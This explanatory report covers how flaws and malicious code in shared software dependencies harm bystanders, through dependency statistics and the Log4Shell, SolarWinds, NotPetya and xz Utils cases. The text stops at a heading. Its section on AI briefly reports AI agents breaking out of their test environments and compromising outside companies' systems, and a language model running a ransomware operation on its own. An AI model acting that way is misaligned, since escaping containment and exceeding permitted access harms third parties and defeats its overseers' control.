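# Collateral damage from indiscriminate AI-driven exploitation of shared software dependencies

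## How a flaw in shared software harms bystanders

Programmers build most software from parts that other people wrote, and thousands of unrelated programs use the same parts. When one part has a flaw, every program that uses it may have the flaw too, and an attacker with automated tools can target them all at once. Many of the people harmed have never heard of the faulty part. AI systems can now carry out much of the work in such attacks.

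A small town council's website, where residents look up bin collection days and pay parking fines, depends on several layers of software. Its rented server runs an operating system, usually Linux, and a web server program that answers requests from visitors' browsers. The hosting company uses a control panel to manage the machine and often many other customers' sites on it. A content management system written in the programming language PHP produces the pages, perhaps with a web framework (a ready-made skeleton for web applications) underneath. Plug-ins supply the payment form and the search box, and each plug-in brings in libraries, which are collections of code for routine jobs such as reading a date or resizing a picture.

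The server, control panel, programming language and framework make up the site's hosting stack, the shared layers that run it. A dependency is software that another program needs in order to work, usually written by someone else. The payment plug-in is a dependency of the council's site. The library that the plug-in uses to read dates is a transitive dependency, a dependency of a dependency, and the council's web officer may well not know it is there. Other councils also use PHP. McGauran (2026), in *Code at the centre of cyber alert seen on more than 40%*, reported that it was visible on more than 40% of the UK council websites in an October 2026 survey.

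### Vulnerabilities, patches and disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit, such as hand over a database or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, but it has no effect until somebody installs it, which can take years. A flaw in jQuery, a JavaScript library for web pages, became public in 2020 together with its patch. It was still in 28% of the commercial codebases covered by Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), an annual report from a company that audits software.

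Publicly known vulnerabilities normally get a CVE number, named after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which dates from 1999. The number consists of a year and a serial number, and it lets a software company and a hospital be sure they mean the same flaw. The two PHP flaws of October 2026 nicknamed PHP2Shell are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Counts of CVE numbers are a poor measure of danger. The Linux kernel had 290 in 2023 and more than 3,500 in 2024, an increase Black Duck attributes to the kernel's own team gaining the authority to assign them.

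Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that both PHP flaws scored 9.2, which counts as critical. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage that allows. It doesn't reflect how many systems contain the flaw, so a flaw in PHP, which by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, can get the same score as one in a program with forty users. The security company Sonatype found that the US National Vulnerability Database had given no severity score to 65% of the CVEs in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, use and change), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*.

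Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability privately tells the software's maintainers, the often unpaid people who review changes to an open-source project and publish its releases. Both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maintainers prepare a patch. Full disclosure instead means publishing the flaw at once, so that the vendor has to act and defenders know they are exposed. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a long dispute in which practitioners argued for full disclosure while vendors and emergency response teams preferred coordination. An embargo protects people only as long as no attacker finds the same flaw. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available is called a zero-day.

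### How concentrated dependence is

In March 2016 the author of left-pad, a tiny JavaScript utility, withdrew it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Although this was not an attack, a large share of the packages on npm stopped installing because they depended on left-pad, directly or through other packages.

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, measured how widespread the problem was by tracing the dependencies of 676,539 npm packages, using records published up to April 2018. The average package listed 2.8 direct dependencies but relied on about 80 other packages, from about 40 maintainers, once indirect dependencies were counted. They also measured what they call a package's reach, the number of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. The top five packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly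 a fifth to a quarter of the registry. Packages run by twenty maintainers together reached more than half of it.

A library's reach is an upper limit on the damage from an accidental flaw, since a program may include the library and never run the faulty part. Reach is a closer estimate of the damage from malicious code. As Zimmermann and colleagues point out, JavaScript does not separate the privileges of code from different packages, so a library for reading dates can do anything the application can.

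Packages also vary considerably around the average of 80. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) reports that npm packages with any dependencies had a median of two direct dependencies and 21 transitive ones. A minority of packages with very large dependency trees probably accounts for much of the gap between 21 and 80.

These figures are history now. For a more recent comparison, Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, took 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and used each registry's own installation tools to list everything that a project pulled in. The averages for five of the ten were:

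| Registry (language) | Direct dependencies | Transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 |
| Packagist (PHP) | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 |

Java programmers list a few large frameworks as dependencies, and those frameworks bring in dozens of other libraries. The comparison with npm is not quite fair, because Arafat included development tools for npm but counted only what Java projects need to compile and run. Fifty projects is also a small sample for numbers that vary so widely.

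Counting methods matter even more for Python. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 packages on PyPI, reports an average of 129.6 transitive dependencies, compared with 6.1 in Arafat, probably mainly because it counts a package each time it appears in the same dependency tree. The trees contain almost 48 million entries but only 57,767 different packages, and one library, zope.interface, accounts for 2.5 million of the entries.

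*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) found that a small number of hubs, mainly testing frameworks and general-purpose utilities, support most Java projects. The sample grew outwards from the 5,000 most heavily used libraries, so it was bound to contain hubs. The result is therefore better evidence of which libraries are hubs than of how unevenly dependencies are spread across the whole registry. A flaw in a testing framework would also tend to expose programmers' own machines before it exposed the public.

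Black Duck audited 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 and found that 98% contained at least some open-source software. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. In a typical codebase, 64% of these components were transitive, meaning that other components had brought them in. These averages may not hold for software in general, because Black Duck sells tools for managing open-source components and much of its sample comes from audits ahead of mergers. Still, a firm probably could not vet 1,180 components by hand.

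A popular component may have no one maintaining it. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) argues that the usual measures of a package's importance do not capture the effects of changes in its maintenance. In Black Duck's sample, 93% of codebases contained components with no development in at least two years.

### A worked example with 500 dependencies

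Suppose a program has 500 dependencies, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the rest. The 0.1% is made up for the sake of the arithmetic. Each dependency is then sound with probability 0.999, and all 500 are sound with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The chance that at least one has a serious flaw is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. With 1,180 components, the average in Black Duck's audits, it rises to 69%.

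If a thousand companies each have 500 dependencies that no other company uses, about 390 of them can expect a serious flaw somewhere, but the flaws are all different, and an attacker has to find each one and build a separate exploit for it. If all thousand companies use the same 500 dependencies, the expected number of vulnerable companies is still about 390, but there is a 61% chance that none of them is vulnerable and a 39% chance that all of them are, on the same day and to the same exploit.

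Programs share many of their components, so a single flaw can make many of them vulnerable at once. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, is the standard example. Companies would not necessarily be safer writing everything themselves. If a thousand companies each wrote their own code for reading dates, their versions would probably have more flaws in total than one popular library, and no single patch would fix them all. But sharing replaces frequent, small accidents with rare, very large ones, and it makes each exploit far more valuable to whoever has it.

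### Attacks with and without a target

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker starts from a vulnerability and hits whoever has it, whereas in a targeted attack the attacker chooses a victim and then looks for a way in. Mass exploitation is the automated form of indiscriminate attack, aimed at every reachable system with a given vulnerability.

Targeted and indiscriminate hacking campaigns can begin in much the same way. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) compares two espionage campaigns that came to light within months of each other. In one, Russian state hackers slipped a backdoor (a hidden way in) into a product of the software company SolarWinds. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or updates they already trust. It gave the hackers access to thousands of organisations, but they disabled almost all of the backdoors unused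 and concentrated on a few victims. In the other, hackers whom the White House identified as Chinese government operatives exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server. They put backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find and protected them only with easily guessed passwords. This exposed tens of thousands of networks to ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and who may have been a greater danger to those networks than the original hackers.

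Adams and colleagues call such harm "collateral damage", and so do many other writers. The term comes from military planning and carries assumptions with it. Romanosky and Goldman (2016), in *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?*, set out the five steps by which American planners estimate it:

1. identify the target;
2. check whether protected people or objects are in range;
3. estimate the harm to them;
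4. look for a weapon that would do less harm;
5. decide whether the expected harm exceeds the military advantage.

The traditional definition of collateral damage assumes that the attacker has chosen a target. Mass exploitation has no such target, so nobody is "near" one, and there is no single advantage to weigh the harm against. The definition also covers only physical damage, while most cyberattacks damage or expose data. Romanosky and Goldman (2017) argue in *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* that unintended effects on data alone should count. This broader definition is useful, but it still assumes that the attacker meant to hit a particular target.

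Here, a bystander is someone who suffers harm either without being singled out by the attacker or without having control over the faulty component.

### Four groups of bystanders

The most obvious bystanders are operators hit only because their systems were reachable. The small firms among the Exchange victims are examples, and the town council would be another. Some of these operators share the blame because they ignored a patch for months. Others do not know what software they are running. Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify told Greig that many organisations first learn of a forgotten PHP server when an attacker finds it. Jardim estimates that roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions. The PHP project no longer patches version 8.1 or earlier.

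A flaw in shared software can harm an operator's customers and the other sites on the same server. A resident who paid a parking fine through the council's site cannot install a patch or inspect the software, and may not hear of a break-in until long after the payment details were stolen. Attackers can also use stolen credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) to break into other systems. Hosting companies put many customers' sites on one machine, and an attacker who gains control of the machine, through a weak site or the control panel, may reach all of them. A shop can therefore lose its data through a flaw in another customer's site, even if it patched its own on the day the patch was released.

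Other people lose a service because its operator shuts it down to protect it. During the PHP2Shell alarm, a British minister told the House of Lords that 32 government services were offline and four partly unavailable, mainly as a precaution while staff installed updates, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider took public services off the network. Downing Street described the British services as small, and some of the sites were back within a day or so, so the disruption to any one person was probably slight. The British shutdowns followed official advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to consider going offline if they could neither update nor apply a temporary protection quickly enough.

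Maintainers lose time triaging vulnerability reports, which means checking whether each one describes a real flaw and how urgent it is, and there are few people to do it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* notes that only a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely used free software. On npm, Zimmermann and colleagues counted an average of 1.35 maintainers over a package's lifetime, and 2.83 for the 5,000 most popular packages. Maintainers fit the definition of a bystander less neatly than the others, because they control the component. But no attacker singled them out, and the load can come entirely from people who mean to help, as it did when AI-written reports began to arrive in large numbers.

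### What AI can do

AI can now do four parts of this work, and each affects bystanders differently. One is finding flaws. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla identified 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. A single Firefox release included 271 fixes from work with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Those discoveries went to defenders, but attackers can use the same ability equally well.

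AI can also build exploits. Within a day of the first public warning about PHP2Shell, the security company watchTowr saw attackers trying tools they had written with AI, none of which had worked at that point. Greig reports that most attackers with AI can produce a working exploit in under an hour, leaving operators very little time to patch.

AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, can run whole attack campaigns. Happe and colleagues date the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself to July 2026. They also stress that nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, so even an attacker targeting one victim may harm others. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker, as happened when agents from OpenAI and from Anthropic broke out of their closed environments during tests of their hacking ability and compromised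 outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The remaining task is writing vulnerability reports. A language model can write a plausible report in seconds, but if the report is wrong, an expert may need hours or days to establish that.

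## Log4Shell, 2021: a flaw in one logging library

Log4j is a free library that Java programmers use to record what happens in a program, such as sign-ins, requests and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The Log4Shell flaw (CVE-2021-44228) let attackers run commands on vulnerable servers over the internet without a password, and it received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. It became public almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it gives a fair idea of what mass exploitation looked like when people still had to write the exploits themselves.

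### From a private report to worldwide scanning

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report from a panel that President Biden set up to study major cyber incidents. It traces the flaw to July 2013, when the volunteers who maintained Log4j accepted an outside contributor's feature for looking up data. The Board concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have spotted the flaw then, but the volunteers had no resources for such a review.

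On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to Apache. Apache decided that an embargo was impractical because so many organisations used Log4j, so its developers prepared the patch in public. Their proposed changes were visible by 30 November, and a trial version of the new release was available by 6 December. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly redacted picture of an exploit on WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm it. Apache brought its release forward and published the patch on 10 December.

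One technology company had seen attempts to use the flaw as early as 1 December, but judged that they looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board searched classified and public evidence and found no other use before 9 December. Log4Shell was therefore a zero-day, but attackers had only about a day to use it before the patch was released. They had much longer before most of the people who needed the patch installed it.

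Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022), in *The Race to the Vulnerable*, recorded the scanning from blocks of unused internet addresses in the United States and Europe. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so nearly all the traffic they receive is scanning. The first scans reached the American addresses late on 9 December and the European ones the next afternoon, and traffic peaked about a week later. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts per second.

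Many of those attempts came from security companies and researchers measuring how far the problem extended. Hiesgen and colleagues found that the benign scanners stopped within weeks while the malicious ones carried on. A few machines accounted for much of the traffic. During the American peak on 19 and 20 December, a single address in Russia sent 80% of it. Shadowserver's *Log4j Scanning and CVE-2021-44228 Exploitation* (2021) counted 69,505 events on its decoy servers in under a week, from only 2,121 addresses.

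The first patch was incomplete, and researchers drawn by the publicity found further flaws. Apache released three more versions by 28 December, so an organisation that had updated promptly might have to update several more times over the Christmas holidays. Log4j still receives new vulnerability reports, and Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* treats one as an example of how AI is changing disclosure.

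Alibaba may have been punished because its engineer reported the flaw responsibly. Chinese and Western media said that China's industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not telling the ministry about the flaw soon enough. The Board could not establish the ministry's reasons, but it worried that such punishment would discourage other researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

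### Why owners could not find it

An organisation had to know it had Log4j before it could install the patch. Apache keeps no list of users, and Log4j usually arrived inside other software.

Google (2021) tried to measure how far the flaw had spread on Maven Central, the Java registry. As of 16 December, 35,863 packages, more than 8% of the registry, had at least one version that depended on the affected code. The average published vulnerability affected 2% of the registry, and the median less than 0.1%. Google soon revised its count. The CVE record had originally listed two parts of Log4j, but a correction made clear that only one, log4j-core, contained the flaw. The new count was over 17,000 packages, or roughly 4% of the registry, which is still about twice the average.

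About 7,000 of the 35,863 packages in Google's larger count depended on Log4j directly. The rest, around 80%, depended on it through other packages, with Log4j five levels down in most cases and as many as nine in some. The maintainers of a package that used Log4j directly had to release a new version first, then the maintainers of whatever used that package had to adopt it and release their own, and so on up to the finished program. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) found that the open-source projects it examined took 5.83 days on average to release a fix. Even at that quick pace, a chain of five projects, each waiting for the one below, would need about 29 days.

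Java's conventions slowed the spread of the fix. Java programmers usually specify an exact version of each dependency, so a fix reaches a program only after someone at each level of the dependency chain updates the version number. JavaScript programmers more often accept a range of versions, and their tools pick up new releases, including broken or malicious ones, the next time they build the program. Within a week maintainers had fixed 4,620 of the packages in Google's larger count, about 13%. Google was impressed by this, but noted that fixes had reached only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws on Maven Central.

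These are all counts of published packages. Many owners of running systems were in a worse position than the maintainers. A hospital that had bought a product containing Log4j often had to wait for the seller to find the library and send an update. In theory, a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, solves the problem of finding the library. But the Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used these lists, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j.

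### Break-ins and the cost of the response

Attackers broke into systems through Log4Shell. Operators of botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and cryptominers, who use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, began using it within a day of its release. One security company told the Board that it had investigated several ransomware incidents between January and March 2022 that began with the flaw, and others saw state-backed hackers using it. But the Board, which consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It found that exploitation was, "somewhat surprisingly", lower than many experts had predicted.

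Wisniewski reached a similar conclusion in *Log4Shell*, a review of the first weeks by the security company Sophos. By early January 2022, Sophos had detected plenty of scanning, but only a handful of the customers whose networks it monitored had faced an attempted intrusion that started with Log4j. Cryptominers were behind most of those attempts.

The response took far more work than these break-ins would suggest. One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 staff hours protecting its own networks, which is more than 16 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. That figure can't be scaled up to a world total, because a small firm might have spent an afternoon and a bank far more than the department. But many organisations described weeks or months of disruption. Staff put off other important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities, and some disconnected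 systems from the network until they could update them. The Board also reported burnout among security staff and feared that some would leave the profession.

Most of the known harm from Log4Shell therefore fell on organisations that had to search for the flaw, whether or not anyone broke in. They were bystanders in both senses, since attackers had not singled them out and they did not control the library. Much of the harm would have arisen even without attackers. The Board points out that if Log4j's developers had found the flaw earlier in a published version, everyone would still have had to locate and replace that version. They could perhaps have done so with less panic.

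### Why the damage was smaller than feared

Wisniewski mainly credits the defenders. The largest cloud services and software companies acted within days, and Wisniewski compares the result to Y2K, when a huge repair effort preceded an uneventful New Year in 2000.

In *A Log4Shell Retrospective*, published by the security company VulnCheck two years after the disclosure, Baines argues that the danger was exaggerated from the start. A program could contain the vulnerable library and still give an attacker no way to run commands. Baines lists twelve products as most of those that attackers could ever have taken over remotely. The list leaves out the game Minecraft and a few obscure products. VulnCheck had linked about 40 hacking groups and botnets to Log4Shell, but their known attacks involved only four of the twelve products.

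Both writers agree that attackers had to adapt the exploit to each product. Wisniewski explains that this was worth automating for a widely used product such as VMware Horizon, a remote-desktop system, because the same attack worked on many customers. Attacks on obscure applications would come later and "at a human pace". That limit depended on the cost of skilled labour in 2021, and AI that can write exploits may weaken it.

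Baines is probably right that most packages in Google's count were never in much danger of a remote takeover, but that doesn't mean the department wasted its 33,000 hours. In December 2021 nobody had Baines's list, and an organisation that guessed wrong about which of its products were exploitable could have lost control of them. Baines's evidence also can't fully establish whether attackers ignored a product because it was hard to exploit or because its owners had already patched it by the time anyone tried.

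The count of four products includes only attacks that somebody noticed and linked to Log4Shell. Reporting of break-ins was mostly voluntary, many organisations did not record whether Log4j had been the way in, and the Board found no central register of breaches. It also acknowledged that its 90-day review had missed some sectors, such as medical devices and home networking equipment. Even an organisation that kept careful records could struggle to tell an attacker's scan from a researcher's.

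Some attackers may have broken in early and then done nothing visible. Wisniewski recalls earlier cases in which Iranian and North Korean hackers installed backdoors before their targets could patch, then waited months to use them. A patch does not remove a backdoor that is already there. The lack of reports makes it almost certain that there was no worldwide wave of ransomware, which would have been hard to hide, but it is weak evidence against quiet espionage.

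### Vulnerable copies five years on

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". Download figures from Maven Central seem to support this. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* reported that 41% of Log4j downloads between February and March 2022 were of versions older than the first patch. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reported that the share had fallen to 13% in 2025, but that this was still more than 42 million vulnerable downloads. Sonatype operates Maven Central and sells tools for blocking vulnerable components.

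The share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but 9% in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* attributes the continued use of old versions mostly to habit. Programmers choose a version once and never look at it again, or a framework brings in an old version that no team considers theirs to update. In addition, 14% of the affected Log4j artifacts (published files) now belong to release lines that no one maintains.

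The 42 million downloads can't be read as a count of vulnerable systems, because automated build systems fetch the same file again and again. Sonatype's own report attributes more than 86% of Maven Central's downloads to three cloud providers. Baines counted running systems instead, and found that in December 2023 about 125,000 machines on the public internet ran software that Log4Shell had once made exploitable. About 94% of them had patched versions, leaving roughly 7,000, and Baines guessed that perhaps half of those were really vulnerable. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) cites 125,000 servers as still potentially vulnerable without mentioning that about 94% were patched. Baines's count leaves out systems inside private networks, where an intruder who has already got in by another route could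 use the flaw to go further.

Singh and colleagues also recorded attempts to use Log4Shell against 209 unused addresses in India, logging 704,407 connections from 5,404 sources between December 2021 and October 2025. Six addresses in Poland made more than half of those connections, all in 2023. Such counts show that someone is still looking for the flaw, but they are weak evidence of how many people are looking or why. GreyNoise's *At the Edge* (2026) reports that 61% of Log4Shell attempts in one week of August 2026 came from a commercial service that checks for vulnerabilities.

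The Board's forecast has held up so far, although few easy targets remain on the public internet. Some of those are very important. *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) reports findings by the security company Hunt.io on a campaign that ran from May to September 2026. An unknown attacker used Log4Shell to run commands on at least two servers linked to Ukraine's state data exchange, one of which held 6.8 million documents. The attack was targeted, and Hunt.io found no sign of mass theft, though the full extent is unknown. The campaign was discovered because the attacker left a folder of tools and records publicly accessible for 17 hours.

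## SolarWinds and xz Utils: malicious code placed in trusted software

The Log4j flaw was accidental, but in the SolarWinds and xz Utils cases, attackers gained access to the software's development process and added malicious code. Ordinary updates then carried it to users. An organisation's best response to Log4Shell was to install the newest version quickly. When an update contains malicious code, however, organisations that update quickly install it first, and those that never update avoid it.

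### The SolarWinds update, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a tool for monitoring and managing computer networks. Much of the US federal government and many of the largest American companies used it. Hackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. The US government later identified the hackers as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

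SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes a trial run in October 2019, when the hackers tested whether they could add code to the company's Orion software. SolarWinds then released versions containing the malicious code between March and June 2020. The hackers had inserted it while an automated system was assembling the software and left the stored source code unchanged, so a programmer who reread the source would have found nothing wrong. Customers received the update from SolarWinds in the usual way and had no particular reason to distrust it. Five months into its investigation, the company still had three theories about how the hackers had first got in.

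SolarWinds disclosed the attack on 13 December 2020. In a filing the next day, it said that roughly 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have the malicious version (Krebs on Security, 2020). The 18,000 figure comes from the company's download records, though some news reports then described 18,000 organisations as hacked. Some customers never installed the update they had downloaded, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers. SolarWinds eventually estimated that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers through the update.

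SolarWinds had reason to prefer a low number, but others arrived at similar ones. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* estimated that about 99.5% of the installed backdoors never got past a first stage, in which they reported where they were but could not yet accept commands. The remaining 0.5% of 18,000 is about 90. SolarWinds and Netresec both worked from records of the internet lookups the backdoors made, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

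The US government's count was slightly higher. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, put it at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), and warned that investigators might find more. The counts could differ because the same hackers also broke into networks by means unrelated to Orion.

Neuberger called the operation "broad and indiscriminate", while SolarWinds believed it was "highly targeted". They were describing different stages. The hackers infected the networks of whoever installed the update, then chose which of those networks to enter. Many of the companies they chose were technology firms, whose products might have offered a way into more networks.

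### What the other recipients had to do

On the day SolarWinds disclosed the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued emergency directive *ED 21-01*. It gave civilian federal agencies until noon the next day to confirm that they had disconnected Orion or switched it off. The order covered a wide range of versions, some of which later proved to be clean. Agencies that complied lost a tool for monitoring their networks when they most needed one.

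In January 2021 CISA set conditions for agencies to use Orion again, based partly on how far the hackers had gone. "Category 2" was for networks that had run the malicious version but where the hackers had done nothing after the backdoor's first signals. To place itself in this category, an agency had to carry out a forensic investigation and tell CISA how it had ruled out anything worse. Before using Orion again, it also had to rebuild the whole Orion installation and reset every account the system had ever used. Even agencies whose version had never contained the backdoor had to upgrade and tighten their settings.

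So an agency that the hackers had ignored still had to prove that it had not been broken into, and some with poor records probably struggled to. GAO found that agencies had kept varying amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

These rules applied only to federal agencies, and private companies could decide how thoroughly to investigate. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, removed Orion from a small number of laboratory systems and employees' machines, although it knew of no effect on its products or customer data. The chip makers Intel and Nvidia were also investigating and had found no sign of harm.

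Estimates of the total cost of this work were little better than guesses. Ed Dubrovsky of the Canadian incident response firm Cytelligence told IT World Canada that a worldwide estimate of $100 billion made no sense, because an attacked organisation does not have to investigate or replace every system it owns. Dubrovsky, whose firm sold this kind of work, expected most mid-sized organisations to spend $500,000 to $5 million. If a tenth of the 18,000 recipients, a share assumed here only to illustrate scale, had each spent $500,000, the total would have been $900 million. SolarWinds itself spent $18 million to $19 million on the incident in the first quarter of 2021, according to CFO.

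CISA's *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise* warned managers of networks that the hackers did enter that removing the hackers completely would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex". Neuberger said that any file or email on such a network had probably been exposed.

### NotPetya, 2017

Three years before SolarWinds, a malicious update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, did far more visible damage. According to SmarterMSP, a trade site for IT contractors, Russian intelligence officers broke into the M.E.Doc servers and used them in June 2017 to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data whether or not the victim paid.

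NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. It could also collect passwords from an infected machine and use them on others, so even fully patched computers were at risk. Craig Williams of Talos, Cisco's security research division, called it the fastest-spreading malicious program the team had seen. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," he told Wired, in an interview that InsideHook quotes.

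The worm soon reached multinational companies far from Ukraine. Wired collected the approximate losses that some of the largest victims reported, in a list carried by the digital newsstand Zinio:

| Company | Business | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Pharmaceuticals | $870 million |
| FedEx | Deliveries, through its European subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Construction | $384 million |
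| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelēz | Snacks | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

The usual estimate of the total, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed it for WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The six losses in the table add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest presumably includes many smaller losses, but without the White House's calculations it is hard to know how much of it rests on assumptions, so the $10 billion figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

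The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, called this unusual at the time.

### How the attackers' choices affected the toll

The United States attributes the SolarWinds attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service and NotPetya to Russia's military. Both attacks began with an update that customers trusted. The SolarWinds hackers could choose which backdoors to use, and they left nearly all of them unused. NotPetya was a worm that spread on its own, so its makers could no longer choose its victims once they released it. Its spread depended on how networks were connected, and a Danish shipping company could suffer as badly as any business in Ukraine.

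The SolarWinds attack cost less than NotPetya partly because the hackers selected their targets, but also because they were spying, whereas NotPetya's makers were destroying data. A worm that only copied emails would not have stopped any ships. If the SolarWinds hackers had used their 18,000 backdoors to wipe every system they could reach, they might have done more damage than NotPetya. But NotPetya's ability to spread by itself explains who its victims were, because it could reach companies such as Merck without its makers knowing they existed.

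The SolarWinds hackers' restraint protected most recipients from theft, but those recipients still had to clean up their systems. The hackers probably held back because every extra break-in would have raised the risk of somebody noticing. Neuberger pointed out that an operation on this scale could turn from espionage into disruption. While the backdoors were in place, the hackers could decide whether that happened, and the recipients had no say.

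NotPetya fits the military idea of collateral damage better than most of the cases here, because its apparent target was Ukraine and the harm spread beyond it. It is harder to say whether its makers wanted the damage abroad or merely did not care. In 2025 and 2026, other attackers used the same self-spreading design in npm packages.

### How xz Utils gained a second maintainer

Breaking into a software company is one way to poison an update. The person behind the xz Utils attack volunteered to help.

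xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. It became part of the ordinary equipment of Linux, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two of the main Linux distributions (complete, ready-to-install versions of the system). In 2021 Collin was still looking after it in his spare time.

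*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and the project's records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless patch. More followed, and they look fine even in retrospect. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

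Kumar then wrote that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied that he was still interested, but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

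The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in collections of stolen data. Cox thinks someone probably invented the complainers to push Collin into sharing control. Jia Tan could change the code directly by December 2022, published a first release in March 2023 and took control of the project's web page in January 2024. Jia Tan's name is on more than 500 patches in several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

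On 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first email, Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor in it. The target was the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, usually OpenSSH. OpenSSH does not use xz directly, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, another large distribution, had modified it to work with a separate piece of software that did. This made xz a transitive dependency of OpenSSH on those systems. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

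### How the backdoor came to light

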